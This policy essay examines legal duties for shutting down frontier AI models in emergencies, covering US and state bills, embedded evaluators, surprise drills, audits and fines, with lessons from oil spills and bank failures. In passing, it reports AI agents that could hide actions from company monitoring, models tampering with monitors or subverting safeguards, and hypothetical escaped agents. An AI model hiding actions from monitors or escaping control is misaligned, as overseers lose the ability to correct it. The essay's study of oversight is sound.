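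The June suspension shows that officials may already have other ways to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official, including the President, could use any other power to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would block some ways of avoiding the safeguards, but an administration could still use export controls and give a different reason. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal department and agency from suspending a model, which would protect companies better but could block a legitimate intervention.

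### The danger of acting too late

The opposite objection is that the evidence these proposals require may arrive after the damage. The Kill Switch Act's emergency power begins only once an incident "has occurred". A model hiding its actions from a monitor counts as an incident, so the power can apply before anyone is hurt. But a credible warning of a future incident would not be enough for an order, even though the bill suggests that developers should respond to such warnings.

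*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control, however small, but would let the government act on those reports only when the danger was large. The Commerce Department would probably have received a report about the Hugging Face breach, but to stop the models it would have had to find that they threatened mass casualties or about $1 billion of damage.

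Anthropic's draft could be slower still. Outside evaluators who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that this period begins only when they complete their assessment. The Hugging Face attack lasted about 60 hours, so a similar attack could begin and end before the deadline. The FRONTIER Act also gives evaluators up to 72 hours after they identify a danger, but the Secretary could issue a first order without waiting for them or for a judge. Requiring a court order need not add much delay, because courts can issue emergency orders within hours, but officials may need more time than that to gather evidence that a judge with no technical training can follow.

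Legislators could reduce both dangers by requiring stronger evidence for more costly orders. If an alarm has a 9% chance of being real, a $10 million restriction is worthwhile only when it would prevent more than about $110 million of harm in a real emergency. A $500 million shutdown would have to prevent about $5.5 billion. A law could let officials order a narrow, reversible restriction for three days on preliminary evidence, but require a judge's approval to extend it. It could also require a judge's approval for a full shutdown, except when waiting even a few hours would be too dangerous.

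### Agreeing on a response without agreeing on the risk

Officials and developers disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and more research may not settle this soon. Mengesha argues that they can still tell one another what they would do if particular events happened. A developer that puts the yearly risk at one in a million and a regulator that puts it at one in 100 can both say what they would do if a model copied itself to an outside server.

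Mengesha proposes a public registry for the answers:

1. An independent panel writes a set of emergency scenarios.
2. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they have set aside.
3. The registry compares the plans and looks for gaps.
4. Exercises and real incidents lead the panel to revise the scenarios.

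Comparing different organisations' plans could reveal problems that nobody would find by reading just one. For example, a developer might plan to cut off every user within ten minutes, while a hospital assumes it will have a day's notice and a cloud company intends to wait for a court order. Each plan looks sensible, but together they would fail. The three organisations could correct this in advance just by talking to one another.

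Mengesha cites experiments to show why people need to know one another's plans. In these experiments, players contribute money to avoid a shared disaster. When they don't know how much they need to contribute, cooperation collapses, even though they would all prefer to cooperate. Mengesha attributes this to their doubts about what the others will do. A registry would reduce those doubts, but it would not tell anyone how much preparation is enough, just as the players didn't know how much money was enough.

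The argument works better for disclosure than for spending. A developer that considers an emergency extremely unlikely may be happy to describe its response but unwilling to pay for spare computers and night staff. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence. Companies might also persuade the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. Mengesha suggests making companies deposit a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. That would help, but it would also give companies a reason to promise as little as possible, as SB 53 already does with its safety plans.

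A registry would still add little to the cost of a shutdown duty, though some of its contents would have to be kept secret from attackers. It can't replace the duty, because a company could disclose that it has no way to stop its model without having to develop one.

### What developers cannot prepare

Even a perfect shutdown leaves much of the work to others. A developer can turn off a model that has attacked a power grid, but only the grid's operator can restore the electricity. Bernardi and colleagues call this wider preparation societal adaptation. It means reducing the harm from AI without changing which models exist or who can use them. They divide it into three kinds of measures, which a cyberattack on a power company can illustrate:

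- **Avoidance** makes a harmful use less likely, for example through agreements between countries to prosecute the attackers.
- **Defence** reduces the chance that the attack succeeds. The company could use AI to find its own weaknesses and share warnings with other companies.
- **Remedy** limits the harm after a successful attack, through spare equipment, rapid repair plans and compensation.

They argue that adaptation becomes more important as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 did. A regulator can supervise a few frontier developers, but not everyone who will eventually be able to train an equally capable model. Adaptation can also make it safer to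 allow useful research. If hospitals and laboratories are better prepared for an epidemic, society has less need to stop scientists from asking AI about viruses.

This argument is stronger for cyberattacks and power cuts than for an engineered virus that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine, or an AI system too capable for people to stop. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and don't claim to know which measures work best. The time available also matters, because if the best openly available models are only months behind the frontier, a hospital may have to prepare for an attack before anyone has seen one like it.

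Legislators should therefore give each duty to whoever can carry it out. Developers should keep the shutdown controls and earlier versions of the model, while hospitals and power companies should keep a way to work without it. Governments have to pay for preparations that no company would profit from selling, such as spare vaccine capacity. The bills in Congress give most of these duties to developers, who can warn a hospital that its AI system is about to stop but cannot make sure the staff still know how to check a prescription by hand.

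## Checking that the preparation is real

It is easy for a developer to write that it will shut down a model within ten minutes, or for a hospital to write that its staff will cope without it. The sociologist Lee Clarke began studying such promises in 1989, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil off Alaska. Clarke went to the public library in Valdez, where the trans-Alaska pipeline ends, and discovered there that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

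### Fantasy documents

The oil industry did have spill plans, which Clarke later called "fantasy documents", meaning plans that promise more than anyone could deliver and so can't guide people in an emergency. In *Mission Improbable*, Clarke argues that organisations still find such plans useful because they make the public and staff feel that someone is in control.

In University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke describes what the industry in Alaska assumed about a spill of 4,000 barrels. Skimming boats would collect 1,000 barrels, and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, for a total of 63% of the oil. Clarke would count 20% as a success and says nobody has achieved that on open water. The planners had applied assumptions that work for small spills in sheltered water to large spills. When the real spill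 came, some of the planes and chemicals for dispersing the oil were as far away as Arizona, according to Clarke's field report.

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, a US House committee asked the five largest oil companies for their spill plans. Waxman (2010) reported in *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* that each plan ran to at least 500 pages, the same contractor had written all five, and four discussed how to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. Markey, in *Opening Statement of Chairman Edward J. Markey (D-Mass.) at Oil CEO Hearing*, added that two companies had copied BP's phone number for an expert who had long been dead. BP claimed it could handle 250,000 barrels a day. Federal scientists later estimated that skimmers collected about 3% of the spilled oil, which works out to under 2,000 barrels a day.

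All five companies relied on the same contractor for their equipment and on the same 22,000 gallons of dispersant in Kiln, Mississippi. This was probably more dangerous than the famous mention of walruses in their plans. Sharing is sensible if spills are rare and happen one at a time. AI developers might similarly share a security firm or a cloud company's emergency staff, but a flaw in widely used software could cause emergencies at several of them on the same day.

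Regulators had approved these plans. Clarke told Grist (2010) that society wants the energy, so everybody takes part in a charade that the risks are under control. After one of his talks to regulators and oil companies, a man whispered to him that "we kind of have to pretend". According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the presidential commission on the spill found another reason, which was that the agency policing offshore safety also collected the government's revenue from drilling. An AI office told both to supervise the industry and to help it grow would have a similar conflict of interest.

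### Plans that banks had to rewrite

Large American banks must write "living wills", plans for closing themselves down in an orderly way if they fail. In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly rejected five of the eight they reviewed, including those of JP Morgan Chase and Bank of America. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) explains that each of the five banks received a list of its plan's faults and had until October 1 to correct them.

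Four banks corrected the faults in their resolution plans, but Wells Fargo left two of its three uncorrected. The regulators barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying any non-bank subsidiary (Federal Reserve, *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions*, 2016). If it had still not corrected the faults, they could have capped the size of some of its businesses and, after two years, made it sell assets. Wells Fargo corrected them, and the regulators lifted the restrictions in April 2017 (Federal Reserve, 2017).

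The bank regulators could reject a plan for failing a legal test and impose a penalty that lasted until the bank fixed the plan. California has neither power over the plans that developers publish under SB 53.

An accepted plan can still go unused. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for it but arranged a merger they judged less disruptive, according to The Asian Banker's *Some lessons for crisis management from recent bank failures*. Nobody can now find out whether the plan would have worked. In an AI emergency, officials may also prefer an improvised compromise to an untested shutdown.

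Several American banks failed that spring too. Travis Hill, then vice chairman of the FDIC, drew the practical lesson that a failing bank must be able to set up a virtual data room quickly, so that possible buyers can examine its records. He voted against a rule whose new planning requirements went far beyond such lessons (Hill, 2024, *Statement by Vice Chairman Travis Hill on the Final Rule*). But the rule also expanded the testing of what banks can actually do (FDIC, 2024). The agency expects such tests to be a key part of its planning for banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets, which have to file less (Orrick, 2024). A short plan with frequent tests would probably suit AI developers better than a 500-page one.

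### Reading the plan

A reviewer could have rejected the Gulf plans in an afternoon by comparing their wording and calling the phone numbers they listed. Reading companies' plans takes little time and can reveal copied text, missing steps and resources that several companies are counting on, but it reveals much less about whether staff can carry out the plans.

Suppose half of all shutdown plans would work. If a reviewer approves 90% of the plans that would work and 75% of those that wouldn't, an approved plan has only a 55% chance of working. If developers instead face a surprise drill, and 95% of working plans and 20% of the others pass, a plan that passes has an 83% chance of working.

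SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a company is following its own plan, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. But a plan can be useless without being false. BP, for example, presumably kept its promise to "assemble a team of technical experts" if it could not control a leak.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants a stricter federal law, but it's right about this gap. Whistleblowers are also a weaker safeguard than they appear, because late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower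 Protections* (2025). The anti-retaliation rule covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. An engineer in the billing department who noticed that the shutdown tool missed some paying customers might not be protected.

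The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* is more hopeful about the design of SB 53, which lets companies choose their safeguards and relies on public bodies to verify their claims. But the paper's recommendations after the law's first year are mostly about verification. California still has to build up a supply of competent evaluators, decide how detailed the companies' plans should be and work out how to sort incident reports by urgency. Early in 2026, the state had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving developers contact details instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The law also doesn't define "discover", although the 15-day deadline starts at discovery. After the first year, the public can read the companies' plans but has little evidence of whether they would work.

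### Independent audits

An auditor can check the plan against the company's records. If the plan requires a monthly shutdown drill, the auditor can ask for the logs, see who took part and check whether anyone fixed what went wrong. Auditors usually look at a sample. If 5% of the records contain a fault, an auditor who reads 20 chosen at random has a 36% chance of finding no faults, and one who reads 60 has a 5% chance. Drill records, even faultless ones, cover only the emergencies that the company chose to rehearse.

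Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers from January 1, 2028. Outside auditors will check whether each developer follows its own safety plan, and the public will see a redacted summary. The full report will go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, according to National Law Review. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the law.

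California has started by regulating AI auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state and keep the records for ten years. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could impair their judgement. They also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the company for what is being audited. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organisations" with state credentials. Newsom later ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early.

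Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so for now a developer in California may still assess itself. An independent audit can, however, help reduce a company's legal liability. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that the industry cannot "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

Independence rules of this kind cover auditors who own shares in a client or used to work there, but not an honest auditor who wants to be invited back. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues, CalMatters reported. The market has few customers, and an auditor with five clients of equal size risks a fifth of its income by offending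 one of them.

The November proposals would let California license verifiers, revoke the licences of those that are not independent or competent enough, and possibly have officials assign verifiers to companies. Good evidence for assignment comes from an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit than auditors the factories had hired, and the factories went on to pollute less. The result should carry over best to things a second auditor could repeat, such as a drill, because nobody can recheck an opinion about a catastrophe that has not happened in the way an inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney.

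Having the state assign verifiers may also just replace commercial pressure with political pressure. A governor who wants AI companies to stay in California could appoint lenient ones, and a governor with a grudge could appoint harsh ones. Experts are also scarce. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since moved to Anthropic, another has moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, and a third works for Transluce, which OpenAI has chosen as an assessor. An adviser has joined OpenAI. They have done nothing wrong, but a strict rule against such connections would disqualify many of the people who know enough to do the work.

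### Evaluators inside the company

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, having tried the idea on a smaller scale that summer with METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit. The terms of these arrangements differ a good deal.

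| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six, since October 2026 | Six, for four months | One from each, for three weeks |
| Access | Broad, but generally not to customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Material on four agreed claims, for particular models and periods | Internal code and documents |
| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff approved by OpenAI; Apollo can ask for others | Some technical staff |
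| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports | A broad summary of a 61-page report |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories, and METR may say whether they were justified | Confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't disclose the redactions |

An evaluator working inside a company can find faults that no one would notice from reading its plan. In the summer pilot, the evaluators found that OpenAI's agents could have hidden hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the faults affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published.

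Apollo's terms are stricter about evidence from conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a model tampered with its monitoring, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* let Apollo say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with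 the assessors.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for some limits. Assessors may work for several competing companies and could carry secrets between them. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, METR handles this at Anthropic by keeping the six evaluators separate, so that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what they see. A narrow question can also produce a clearer answer. Apollo, for example, will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their safeguards. That answer would be more useful to a regulator than a general impression that the company is careful.

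The right to describe redactions imposes little burden and should be standard. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the redactions it noted. That statement tells readers roughly how far to trust the rest of the report. The public summary of the summer pilot could not offer the same assurance.

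Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, has less favorable terms than METR and needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

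Even bank examiners can see a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. An embedded evaluator therefore needs to report to someone who can order repairs. Newsom's September order raised the possibility of placing state-credentialed verifiers inside frontier companies, which could give evaluators someone with that authority to report to.

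### Drills without warning

The Deepwater Horizon crew held regular fire drills, which probably saved some lives, according to *Contingency Planning*. The crew got out using a procedure they had practised. But neither BP nor the government seems to have run a full-scale test of the plans for the worst spill, and the engineers trying to stop the oil had to invent methods as they went along.

Surprise matters because a company can prepare for a drill if it knows the date. Suppose the only people who can shut down a model work 40 hours a week. A drill scheduled for a Tuesday morning, when they are at work, would miss the problem. A drill at a random hour has a 76% chance of falling outside their working hours, and the chance that three such drills would all miss the problem is about 1%.

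A regulator could test whether a developer can suspend a model by ordering it to cut off a random 1% of users for ten minutes, leaving out those who depend on the model for safety. It can't switch off the whole model as a test while hospitals are using it. At the $500 million a day assumed earlier for a full suspension, the partial cutoff would cost about $35,000. It would show whether somebody answers the phone, has the authority to act and can find the right controls, but not whether the developer could reach every copy of the model at every cloud company. A full rehearsal on a model that is about to be retired would help check that.

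The November proposals would require large developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down. According to ARCUS, the oil spill commission similarly wanted companies drilling in the Arctic to demonstrate that they could respond to a spill there. The location matters because a boom that works in a warm harbour may fail in ice. For the same reason, a developer should rehearse a shutdown with its real staff and customer accounts, not on a copy of the system that engineers have cleaned up for the rehearsal.

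Even unannounced drills only test responses to events that the organiser has imagined. They can also cause accidents. The Chernobyl disaster began during a test of the plant's emergency power.

### Investigating after an incident

Although a real incident is the best test of a plan, someone should check earlier whether the plan would work. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reports investigators' finding that BP's only tested method of stopping a deepwater blowout was to drill a relief well, which takes a long time. The investigators also found that the government had at most four or five employees in Houston to oversee BP's efforts, one of whom compared the job to standing in a hurricane. Reviewing the government's plan as well as the company's could have revealed the staffing problem years earlier.

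Near misses offer some of the same evidence as disasters, with much less harm. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in outside evaluators to investigate, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A law could make such investigations automatic and assign them to people who neither regulate nor sue the company. In American aviation, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but can't fine anyone, and lawyers can't use its conclusions about the cause in a damages case, so airlines have less reason to be guarded with the board.

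An investigation explains one sequence of events, which may have depended on luck. If a developer stopped an escaped agent only because an employee happened to be working late, the next escape could end differently. Investigators should therefore ask what would have happened without that luck and use that scenario in the next drill.

### When a fine becomes a price

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if doing so saves more than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a developer saves $5 million a year by leaving its emergency desk unstaffed at night, and the state has a one in five chance of noticing. The fine must exceed $25 million to deter it. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, although a court might count several violations.

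| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 3% | 3% |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | $20 million a day | 4% a day | 0.1% a day |

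The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, a thousandth of the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage. The fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest company that owes the law's fuller duties. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that amount every 26 minutes.

The Kill Switch Act, with fines of up to $20 million a day, is far tougher on small developers. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1.4 million a day and could not pay the maximum fine for long. But a company with $20 billion takes in $55 million a day. It could defy an order, keep a profitable model running, pay the maximum fine and have $35 million a day left before its other costs. It probably wouldn't, because customers and courts would object, but the fine alone might not stop it. Setting the fine as a percentage of revenue, as the EU does, avoids this problem.

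A small fine can be worse than none if people start to see it as a fee. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres that began fining parents a small amount for collecting their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents had apparently felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, and felt less guilty once they were paying for it. Similarly, an AI developer's safety team could argue that the law requires a drill and be overruled because a finance director points out that the fine for skipping it is at most $1 million.

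Very large fines give companies a reason to hide bad news. If a failed drill costs $50 million, developers will fight to keep the drills easy. It would be better to let a developer fail a drill without a fine, provided it reports the failure and fixes the fault by a deadline, and to save the heavy penalties for concealment. SB 53 caps the fine for a false statement at $1 million, the same as for a missing document.

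Regulators can also withhold something the company wants, as they did with Wells Fargo. If a developer fails a drill, an AI regulator could bar it from releasing a more capable model until it passes. For the model discussed earlier, which would earn $10 billion a year, each week of delay would postpone about $190 million in revenue. The penalty grows with the size of the business without anyone having to calculate it, and it ends when the developer fixes the problem. A penalty this powerful needs a right of appeal to a court, for the same reasons shutdown orders do.

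### Revising the rule

A preparedness duty written in 2025 is already becoming outdated. According to McGuireWoods (2025), California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 each year, taking account of federal and international standards and comments from interested groups. The legislature can ignore these recommendations. Requiring it to vote on them on a fixed date would make that harder, and having the duty expire a year or two after that date would give both sides a reason to negotiate.

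Legislators will need to revisit the computing threshold first. A handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's article on Illinois. If each model needed a team the size of Apollo's for four months, 30 models would take about 60 person-years of work and 200 would take 400. Raising the threshold would keep the workload manageable, but it would exempt models that are no safer just because more companies can build them. Legislators could instead keep the basic duties for every model over the current threshold and require embedded evaluators only for models that tests show to have dangerous capabilities.

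A law can also list in advance the evidence that would change it:

| What the regulator learns | Change to the rule |
|---|---|
| Several developers fail surprise drills in the same way | Add a fixed rule for that weakness |
| An incident reveals a danger that no plan covered | Require every developer to plan for it within 90 days |
| Smaller models reach the capabilities that justified the duty | Lower the threshold |
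| Audits find nothing for three years that drills had not already found | Hold fewer audits and keep the drills |
| A required document has never affected a decision | Repeal the requirement |

A regulator could observe each of these within a few years. The list should include costs, which a regulator can measure fairly well and which may turn out far higher than anyone expected. It should leave out the number of years without a catastrophe, because a clean record proves so little. Illinois will have its first audits in 2028, so a review in 2030 could compare two rounds and check whether developers had fixed the faults found in the first.
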